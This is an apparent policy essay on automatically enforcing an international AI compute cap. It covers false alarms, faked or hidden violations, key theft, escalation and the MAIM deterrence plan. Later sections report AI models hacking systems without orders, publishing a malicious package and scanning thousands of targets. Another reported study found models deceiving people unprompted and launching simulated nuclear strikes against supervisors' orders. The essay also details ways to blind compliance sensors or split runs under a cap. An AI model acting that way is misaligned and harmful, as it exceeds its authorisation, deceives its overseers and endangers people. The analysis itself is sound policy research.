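The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. The 1980 alarm is a good example of this complexity. Podvig's blog post *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) observes that the constant test messages were a clever feature for monitoring the lines but created a new way for the system to fail.

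The rival view is that well-run organisations can manage dangerous technology with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what this is supposed to take:

- leaders who put safety first
- backup channels for communication and decisions
- authority for the people closest to a problem to respond to it
- a strong safety culture and constant training
- a habit of learning from accidents and near misses

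Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that this research has limited value for complex, high-risk systems.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives, although the weapons had looked like a good case for the optimists because the military took safety very seriously and there had been no accidental nuclear war. In one close call, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for a saboteur and set off an alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm that sounded there was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off.

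Sagan mostly agreed with Perrow. He argued that defense officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than admit that they had designed parts of the command system badly. But in the book's conclusion, which *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes, he grants that the organisations did better than anyone should reasonably have expected, though worse than people knew.

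Near misses can't easily settle the argument, because each side can cite them as evidence. Sagan called this "the catch 22 of close calls", according to the Hudson Institute. Hart and Goldwater thought that in 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the machine's error. The GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

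The later record is mixed too. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD set up a separate $16 million test centre so that it would no longer have to test software on the live system. Four years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events had not stopped. However, the National Security Archive cites Blair's finding that the failures after 1980 did not trigger alerts. NORAD seems to have become better at handling errors without eliminating them.

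This dispute matters less for an automatic trigger than it might seem. Both schools can agree that in 1979 and 1980 the equipment failed and people caught the failure. An automatic trigger would take authority away from the people closest to the problem, and that authority is one of the optimists' conditions. It would also tighten the coupling that worried Perrow, because its purpose is to remove the pause between an alarm and a penalty.

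Rival states would probably also find it harder to learn from mistakes. Podvig notes that secrecy inside nuclear organisations limits what they can learn. If a meter gave a false alarm in a Chinese data centre, American engineers would want to examine the machine and its records, and China might refuse.

Backup detectors can create new problems. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites may make the sites less secure, partly because people may be less careful if they expect others to do the checking. Two inspectorates monitoring the same AI cap could also come to rely on each other in this way.

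### What could look like a violation of an AI cap?

Missile warning officers knew what an attack was, but a compute meter has to distinguish a forbidden training run from legal work that may use the same chips in much the same way. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding the better attempts. Generating those attempts can look very much like serving customers. A detector that classified all such work as training would flag innocent companies, while one that ignored it would miss violations.

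A meter can miscount even if no one has tampered with it. Suppose inspectors estimate a run's size from the number of chips and the hours they worked, assuming that the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. If the chips ran at only 30%, a legal run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP would appear to be about 1.07 × 10²⁴, just over the cap in MIRI's draft. An H100 can also perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format could double or halve the estimate.

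Crashes cause a different problem. If a developer planned a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP but had to repeat 15% of the work after hardware failures, the chips would perform 1.035 × 10²⁴. The meter would count the operations correctly, but the treaty would have to specify whether the repeated work counted.

If every site used the same meter and the same assumption about chip speed, they would all share these errors, and adding more sites or meters would only repeat them. A check on electricity use would be more independent, though it could not identify the work the chips were doing.

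Outages can look like tampering, especially if they happen at a suspicious moment. Barrett imagines a Russian satellite that detects flares near American missile fields and then goes silent because debris has hit it. Its operators would have to consider sabotage. Similarly, if a data centre lost its connection to the inspectors just after its power use rose, the cause could be a storm, or the owner could have cut the cable.

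Rare faults also become common when there are enough devices. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips, each with a tamper sensor that gives a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average. The data centre would then have about 50 false alarms a year, or nearly one a week. Requiring hundreds of sensors to go off together would keep these isolated errors from activating the trigger, but a cooling leak or a bad software update might set off hundreds at once.

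A state could also do everything right and still have its notice fail to arrive. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large scientific rocket from Norway, and the warning system apparently gave an alarm. Norway had announced the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators. A declared training run could trigger a penalty in the same way if an office failed to pass on the declaration.

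One way to reduce false triggers is to keep the trigger simple. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* recommends using as little software as possible in nuclear command systems and keeping AI out of them, because engineers cannot show that AI is reliable enough. By the same reasoning, a basic operation counter would be easier to verify than an AI judge. But simplicity is not enough, since the fault in 1980 came from a very simple chip.

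### Would people make fewer mistakes?

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that human judgment also produces false alarms. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons, but their search afterwards found no stockpiles. Iraq might have fared better under a fixed rule with a published error rate than it did with governments that already expected to find it guilty.

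People also handled the 1980 alarms rather badly. Podvig points out that officers could see from the sensors that nothing was coming, yet gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. On 3 June they escalated to a more senior conference after apparently deciding that the data were false. On 6 June SAC sounded the alarm again, although everyone knew that the system had been producing errors, and kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop does not guarantee anything by itself.

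Petrov's reasons for doubt were useful because they came from outside the warning system. He considered the politics of the time, what a sensible attack would look like and how far he trusted the equipment. Engineers could write some of this into a rule, for instance by giving less weight to a new detector, but listing every reason for doubt in advance would be much harder. An AI cap would also start with new equipment, so false alarms might be most common in its first years, when the two states trusted each other least.

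The strongest reason to expect fewer false triggers under an AI cap is the extra time to check alarms. Soviet planners expected to have 15 minutes at most, whereas even a data centre with 50,000 H100s would need about 14 hours to reach MIRI's cap. The checks that took officers six minutes in 1979 would easily fit in that time. Violations may also be more common than nuclear attacks, which would make a larger share of alarms real.

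More time helps most with temporary errors. If a meter gives a random wrong reading one day, it will probably give a correct one the next. But if it uses the wrong chip speed, it will give the same wrong reading every day of the run, and the repetition may make inspectors more confident in that reading. To find that kind of error, someone has to check the meter itself, and an automatic rule will not include that check unless its designers foresaw the problem.

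## Could someone fake, provoke or hide a violation?

Faulty equipment can cause a false trigger by accident, but people could also cause one on purpose, or hide a real violation so that it triggers nothing. A fixed trigger makes both easier, because anyone who knows the rule knows what to imitate and what to avoid. Keeping the rule secret would not help much, because an automatic penalty can deter a rival only if the rival understands it. A council that suspected a trick could wait for more evidence, but a fixed rule would impose the same penalty for a convincing forgery as for a real breach.

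| Deception | Who gains | Result under a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider frames State A | A third state or group that wants A, or both rivals, weakened | A suffers the penalty |
| State B fakes evidence against A | B, by slowing a competitor | A suffers the penalty |
| A blinds or misleads the sensors | A | No penalty |
| A stays just under the line | A | No penalty, because A has broken no rule |

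### Framing a state

Hackers already disguise their attacks as the work of other countries. During the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, malware disrupted the organisers' computers. To mislead investigators, the attackers had planted code that resembled the work of North Korean hackers. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A rule that quickly penalised the apparent attacker could have punished North Korea.

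The AI tool used in an attack is a poor clue to who used it. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how groups linked to China used Claude, an American model, against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, warns that it is often hard to tell who is responsible when a hostile state, a proxy or a criminal group uses an autonomous agent.

An outsider could also provoke a real violation. If someone broke into a data centre in State A and used its chips for a run above the cap, an accurate meter would report a breach, and A would be accused even though it was the victim. A third state too weak to damage A's data centres itself could use this method to have them shut down under the treaty.

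State B has a different motive, which is to reduce A's lead in AI. If A were six months ahead, a two-month shutdown could remove a third of that lead. In the earlier game, B lost 8 points if the penalty was triggered falsely, so it had no reason to fake a violation. But switching off A's chips might hurt B very little, which is part of what makes that penalty suitable for automation. The less a penalty hurts the state that imposes it, the more tempted that state is to fake the evidence.

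### Blinding the sensors

Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, is the best-known case of false sensor readings. The malware made the machines run in ways that damaged them while replaying recordings of normal readings, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. This worked even though the plant was not connected to the internet and its engineers wanted accurate data. A state cheating on an AI cap would have an easier task, because it would own the building and need to mislead only the foreign inspectors.

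The deception at the Iranian plant was incomplete. International inspectors had their own cameras there, separate from the controls, which recorded workers removing unusually large numbers of centrifuges. The footage showed that something was wrong, but not what had caused it.

Large-scale cheating should be harder to hide than small-scale cheating. Tampering with a few chips allows only a small violation, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), and Ansari thinks that even a government with a specialised laboratory could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one. The more serious danger is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari therefore recommends tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof hardware.

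The detection software is less well tested. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as electricity use and network traffic, but this was in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them on disguised work.

The treaty also has to specify what happens when a sensor stops transmitting. If an outage counts as a violation, an outsider can frame State A by cutting a cable, but if it doesn't, State A can hide a violation by cutting the cable itself. A grace period for repairs helps in both cases, but a violator can use that time to continue its run.

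### Staying just under the line

A state can gain a good deal without faking anything by using the "salami tactics" Schelling described, in which one side takes a series of steps, each too small to be worth a fight. Automation helps against steps that cross the line, because a fixed rule would penalise a run 1% over the cap that a government might ignore. But State A also knows from the rule exactly how much it can do without any penalty.

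Ansari compares splitting up a training run to money launderers splitting large deposits to stay under a bank's reporting threshold. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. One calculation that Ansari cites divides that training into 58 pieces of 10²² FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows without approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a small violation at declared sites and another at hidden ones could add up to a large one.

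American banking law makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report. A treaty could similarly count related training runs as one, but somebody would have to decide which runs were related, because a meter can't measure that. Allowing for measurement error also loosens the limit. If designers set the trigger 10% above the cap to protect honest states from a miscounting meter, the actual limit is 10% higher.

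### Who answers for an agent that nobody ordered?

Even if the evidence is genuine and everybody agrees on what happened, the two states could still disagree about who was responsible. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report by European and Chinese experts, separates technical, political and legal attribution. Roughly, these mean tracing an operation to its source, publicly blaming a government, and establishing that a state is responsible in law. Sensors can help with technical attribution, but only legal attribution can show that a state broke international law, and the report records differing views on how the legal standards apply online.

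In 2026, AI models attacked computer systems without anyone ordering them to. In July the AI platform Hugging Face reported a security breach, and a few days later OpenAI admitted that its own models had caused it, according to *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026). That prompted the search in which Anthropic first discovered the Claude break-ins. One Claude model published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems, and another scanned about 9,000 targets, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). None of these attacks broke a compute cap, but an agent that took over enough chips could break one before its company or government noticed.

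Under the usual rules, a state would probably not be responsible for such an agent. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility covers private conduct only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied a demanding test of control to the contras, Nicaraguan rebels the United States financed and supplied. It held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the rebels' abuses in general. A government that later adopted the conduct as its own, perhaps by keeping and using a forbidden model, would be more likely to be held responsible.

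*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that the acts of a state's own organs count as acts of the state, so if a military cyber command fields an AI system, an attack is attributed to the state no matter who or what carried it out. A cheating government would therefore want its forbidden run to look like a company's accident.

A treaty could close that gap by making each state answer for every training run on its territory. Governments would then have a strong reason to supervise their companies, and nobody would have to prove that an official ordered the run. But this rule would also make it much easier to frame a state, because an outsider would only need to cause a breach, not fake an official's involvement. A threat also cannot deter a government from allowing something it does not know is happening.

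A compromise would be to punish a state for how it responds. International law already has a principle of "due diligence", under which a state should take reasonable care that nobody uses its territory to harm other states. Under a cap, State A might have to stop the run, preserve the records and hand over the model for deletion. Failing to do so would be the government's own act. But people would have to judge whether it had tried hard enough, and Chatham House (2026) sees important limits on what international law can do to constrain and punish hackers who act for states.

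The European Union is pursuing the companies rather than the United States. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. It asked both for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. The law exempts research, so lawyers question whether it covers incidents during testing. The process is slow, but companies need not wait for a verdict to stop an agent. CEPA suggests authorising them in advance to take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as suspending the agent.

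### What if somebody can forge the signatures?

Sensor reports depend on the same kind of digital signature as chip licences. A valid signature shows that a reading was signed with the sensor's private key and has not been altered since. It does not show that the reading is true, because a sensor fed false inputs will sign a false reading. It also proves nothing if someone else has the private key or can forge signatures without it.

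On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and are not publishing their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which come from NIST, the US standards agency, and rely on different mathematics. They had already told the US government, and they plan to move their own systems to stronger cryptography by the first half of 2027 rather than in several years. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the announcement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets.

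Nobody outside a small group knows whether these weaknesses would affect an AI treaty. Petrie's main chip lock uses ECDSA, a common signature algorithm that is not one of the post-quantum standards, and has its public keys built permanently into the circuit. This prevents an owner from replacing the keys, but also prevents anyone from repairing the chip if the algorithm fails. Petrie foresaw this danger and recommended mixing several kinds of lock on each chip, including some that use quantum-resistant algorithms and ideally a few that use no cryptography.

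Fear of forgery could do political damage before anyone forges a reading. Two American companies and the US government know which algorithms are weak, and China may not. If a treaty's sensors used one of those algorithms, China might reasonably fear that the United States could forge evidence of a Chinese violation. If China had cheated, it could make the same complaint about a genuine reading. Using the post-quantum standards from the start would be safer, but they are newer, and each state would still have to trust that the other had not secretly found a flaw in them.

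### One stolen key

A thief could steal a poorly guarded private key without breaking the mathematics behind it. What the thief could then do depends on which key was stolen.

| Key | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| The key that signs licences | Keep forbidden chips running |
| A sensor's key | Report a false breach or hide a real one |
| A chip's own key | Make the chip appear to be somewhere else |
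| The key that signs chip software | Make harmful software look genuine |

The last is the most dangerous to a state that has complied. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, warns that whoever holds the manufacturer's key can pass off altered firmware as genuine. If every AI chip in a country accepted updates under one such key, anyone who stole it and managed to deliver an update could switch them all off without any violation or official decision. The thief might also keep the theft secret until a shutdown would do the most harm.

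A rival may not have to steal a key if it can plant flaws in the enforcement hardware, a possibility that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers. A signal or a timer could then disable the chips, or the flaws could cause occasional, hard-to-trace errors that spoil another state's work. The paper compares such errors with Stuxnet. A state that installed this hardware under a treaty would therefore have to inspect it as carefully as it would inspect a weapon.

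### Sensors and keys in several hands

Sharing out the sensors helps, but much depends on the rule for combining their reports. Suppose A and B each own one sensor at A's data centre. If a penalty requires both sensors to report a breach, A can hide any violation by corrupting its own. If one report is enough, B can frame A by faking a report from its sensor. Adding a neutral party's sensor and requiring two of the three to agree stops either rival from cheating with its own sensor alone, but each could still succeed by also fooling the neutral one, whose owner would become the obvious target for hackers and bribes.

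The same rule protects fairly well against outsiders. If an outsider has a 10% chance of corrupting each sensor, independently of the others, the chance of corrupting at least two of the three is 2.8%. If all three run the same software, a single flaw could raise that chance back to 10%.

Keys can be divided too. Petrie recommends a quorum, in which several independent holders must cooperate to sign anything. If any three of five holders can sign, and each has a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief, the chance of one thief getting enough keys is about 0.1%. Using separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case for varied chip designs, since an attack on one design would affect only a fraction of all chips.

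Dividing a key gives its holders power over each other. If every update needs both American and Chinese signatures, neither state can secretly send a shutdown order, but either can block an urgent repair. Either can also stop the other's chips by refusing to sign if every licence needs both signatures. Requiring multiple signatures also doesn't protect against a flaw in the mathematics behind them, because someone who can forge one holder's signature can probably forge them all.

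### Inspections and the price of a false accusation

An inspection before any penalty would expose many remote forgeries, because someone who faked one signal would also have to make the electricity records, the number of chips in the building and the stored files match it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose surprise visits to suspect data centres, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another. No member used that power in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared a retaliatory inspection or revealing how they had learned about a suspicious site. Making the visit automatic after an alarm would remove that hesitation.

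Inspectors still need A to open the gate, and a violator gains from every hour of delay. The treaty could let the penalty start if A refused to admit them by a deadline. A government's refusal would be much harder for an outsider to fake than a meter reading. But a two-day inspection would come too late to stop a 14-hour run, and it would not help much if the framer had really used A's chips.

Penalties for false accusations would deal more directly with B's temptation to fake a breach. Suppose B gains 6 points if a faked breach succeeds. If inspectors expose half of all fakes, a penalty of more than 6 points means B loses points on average by faking. If they expose only a fifth, the penalty has to exceed 24 points.

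A fine that large could also deter honest accusations. If B were 70% sure of a violation and would lose 24 points for being wrong, it would lose 7.2 points on average by accusing A, but only 5 by letting a breach pass. The fine should therefore apply only to deliberate fabrication, not to honest mistakes. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much milder. If its executive council finds that a member abused a challenge inspection, it considers whether that member should pay some of the inspection's cost.

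Proving that a state fabricated a violation also requires showing who forged the evidence. An outsider who planted a false reading in B's sensor could get both states punished, A for the supposed violation and B for fabricating it.

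## Could automatic penalties lead to war?

A state may retaliate if it thinks a penalty is undeserved. Even a deserved penalty could start a conflict if the violator expects something worse to follow. Nobody has enforced an AI cap automatically, so the evidence comes from theory and from other automated systems, including language models that play national leaders in simulated crises.

### When a shutdown looks like an attack

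Suppose 50,000 chips in State A suddenly stop working. A's government knows about the treaty, but at first it can tell only that something has disabled part of its infrastructure, which might also happen at the start of a war. If some of those chips also process radar images, A's generals have lost part of their warning system when they most need it. Horowitz describes a similar danger in military networks that handle both nuclear and conventional forces, where even a conventional conflict could put nuclear systems at risk.

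A published rule should calm State A, since A can look up how large the penalty is and what comes next. That works only if A believes the rule caused the shutdown. After a forged or mistaken trigger, A would know it had not broken the cap and might reasonably conclude that State B had used the treaty as cover.

A's computers might also respond before its government does. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, "war"?* that states could in effect let machines start a war through "automated self-defense", such as automatic responses to cyberattacks. A defensive program could easily classify a remote command that switches off A's chips as a cyberattack. It is less likely to misclassify an expiring licence this way, because nothing enters A's network when the licence runs out.

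### Machines that answer each other

If A's program responds to the shutdown by disabling some of B's computers, and B has a similar program, the two could keep retaliating. The total damage depends on whether the replies shrink or grow. If each is 20% smaller than the last, the total never exceeds five times the damage from the first blow. If each is 20% larger, the tenth reply does about six times as much damage as the first blow, and later replies do even more. Ten replies a minute apart would be over before most governments could meet, but ten replies a week apart would leave more than two months for talks.

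*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the fear that AI will cause "flash wars". The term echoes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs made American share prices fall suddenly.

That afternoon, in an already nervous market, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly passed them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster. American regulators later found that in one stretch of 14 seconds these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

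At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% for the day. Then a safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about 20 minutes. Exchanges cancelled some 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Economists still argue about how much the selling program contributed, and a trader in London later pleaded guilty to spoofing the market with orders he meant to cancel. But prices could collapse without any program malfunctioning, because each could follow its own rule and still make the others behave worse.

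A treaty dispute over an AI cap would probably escalate more slowly than the crash did, but it would be harder to stop. Trading programs react to each other's trades, whereas a compute trigger reacts to a FLOP count, which doesn't rise when the other state imposes a penalty. Two triggers would therefore form a loop only if at least one state had also automated its retaliation against penalties, as in the earlier example of incompatible American and Chinese commitments. Tariffs and expiring licences also take days or weeks to work. The exchanges had authority over the traders and could pause the market or cancel a sale, but nobody has that authority over the United States and China.

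### Striking the trigger first

A state could also start a conflict by attacking the enforcement system before it imposes any penalty. Schelling explained this kind of danger in "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling asked whether this mutual fear could strengthen a temptation to strike first that was initially too weak to cause an attack, until one side attacked.

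Suppose State A has obeyed the cap but would lose 10 points if the trigger fired. It could destroy the trigger, but it would lose 4 points through reprisals and damaged relations. Attacking makes sense if A puts the chance of a penalty above 40%. A thinks the chance is 30%, which makes its expected loss from waiting 3 points, so it doesn't attack.

State B can't be sure that A will wait. To protect the trigger, B sets it to fire whenever it loses contact with its sensors, which makes it fail-deadly. A storm or a broken cable could now start a penalty, and A's estimate rises to 50%. A now expects to lose 5 points by waiting, so it attacks. B's precaution was supposed to prevent this attack but caused it, even though neither state wanted a fight and A never broke the cap.

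Accuracy therefore matters for peace as well as for fairness. The single detector in the earlier example had a 70% chance of punishing a compliant state within ten years, so A would lose 7 points on average by not attacking. With two independent detectors, the chance was 1% and the average loss would be a tenth of a point. But a more accurate trigger gives a state that plans to cheat more reason to attack.

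The attack also has to prevent the penalty. Destroying the office that issues hardware licences would gain A little, because its chips would stop anyway when their licences ran out. Destroying missiles aimed at A's data centres would remove the threat. Horowitz calls a situation strategically stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first when both want to avoid war. By that standard, a penalty carried out by missiles is more dangerous than one carried out by expiring licences, even if both would stop the same chips.

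### What does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction leave to people?

The best-known plan for deterring AI projects with force is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival used AI to gain lasting dominance. The threatened power could secretly disrupt the rival's training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Expecting this, each state would hold back from seeking such dominance.

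The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But MAIM relies on sabotage before the harm happens. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. They also want states to agree on a ladder of increasingly severe sabotage, keep discussing their red lines and open projects to inspection.

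MAIM is not an automatic system, and automating it would change a good deal.

| Question | MAIM as proposed | An automated version |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the sabotage? | Leaders judge that a rival's project threatens them | A measurement crosses a fixed line |
| How severe is it? | Leaders choose a step and can pause to talk | A rule sets each step in advance |
| How exact is the red line? | It can start vague and become clearer in talks | It must be exact from the start |
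| Who can hold back? | The state making the threat | Nobody, unless the system has an override |

Automation would stop a government from backing down, but it would be hard to distinguish a recursion from ordinary work with a meter, so an automatic penalty would probably need a simpler threshold, such as a FLOP cap. The penalty would also need a weapon already in place, perhaps malware that B had hidden in A's data centres. If A found the malware, it would look like B was preparing to attack. If B expected A's next security update to remove the malware, B would have a reason to use it before the update.

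Critics doubt that the red lines would work even with people in charge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that states must communicate the lines clearly and be able to monitor them. It adds that security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal assumes. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.

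Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They also argue that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test where that line is. The example is only partly convincing, because few governments have much to gain from approaching the threshold for nuclear war, whereas AI companies would profit from working as close as possible to a limit on research.

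The other main dispute is about escalation. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early, according to Hendrycks and Khoja's summary. They also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a state, because it would lose about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival wreck it.

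In the earlier game, where successful cheating gained A 5 points, a one-third chance of punishment was enough to deter it. If sabotage only undoes A's work, and A loses half a point in wasted effort, the chance of sabotage has to exceed 91% to deter A. Automation would therefore matter more under MAIM than under a system with heavier penalties, but even with a fully automatic response, the chance of sabotage could not reach 91% unless B detected nearly every violation.

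Hendrycks and Khoja answer that further escalation would force a state that continued its project to spend heavily on protecting it, which would reveal the state's intentions. They also think the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, since frightened states would be tempted to attack even without MAIM. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives them some support. In its simplest model of the United States and China, both do best by cooperating, but each ends up sabotaging the other. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable.

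Neither side has shown that its preferred world is safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence and an AI race both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but cannot determine which raises it more. Wildeford is sceptical of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney have also questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead, because the two are probably only months apart.

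Others would rather make states less afraid of coming second. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the AI industry harder to disrupt. Their proposal conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, and resembles Horowitz's argument that states confident in their second-strike capability take fewer risks.

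### What happened when language models played national leaders?

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about an AI race in which players who saw their governments falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the frontrunner from deploying its AI. Researchers have run similar experiments with language models as the players. Those experiments are relevant to automatic penalties because models may advise leaders in a crisis, and an AI judge or enforcer would have to make some of the same choices by itself.

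A 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest, had eight copies of one model each lead an invented country while another model described the results of their actions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate early on, sometimes without warning. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. In 2025 Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Some models deceived people without being instructed to, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, problems that better reasoning did not remove.

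Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew this was an accident.

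In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the simulated accidents escalated to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions.

After one player took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time, so threats and punishment usually failed to calm the conflict. Deadlines also seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A licence that expires on a known date would give a real government a deadline too. However, Payne's games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

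Payne also suggests that believable threats can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible and reached the nuclear options on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played one game, so differences between the models may explain the outcomes better than credibility does.

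A larger test found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios and turned them into 9,514 questions by changing the country and the wording. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

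The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias. Still, two states would be unlikely to accept an AI judge whose verdict could change if the question were repeated or the accused country had a different name.

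Much of the violence in these games may come from how researchers set them up. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. These players could also write their own moves, while Payne's picked from a menu. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say which difference mattered. If the goal led to the nuclear use, treaty enforcement could carry the same risk, because an AI enforcer would also have an explicit goal.

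None of these experiments included an automatic penalty for breaking an AI cap, and they are weak evidence about how real states would behave. Unlike a president, a model has no family or country to lose in a nuclear war. Leaders can also delay, ask for more information or call an ally, options that a fixed list of answers often leaves out. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers in a small sample of arms-control questions. Models did so in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

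Models may also repeat what they have read. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. Running one model a thousand times measures that model more precisely, but does not show whether a government would act the same way. Researchers have no real nuclear war between great powers to compare the results with. Developers have also since released stronger models.

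### Could a predictable penalty prevent a war?

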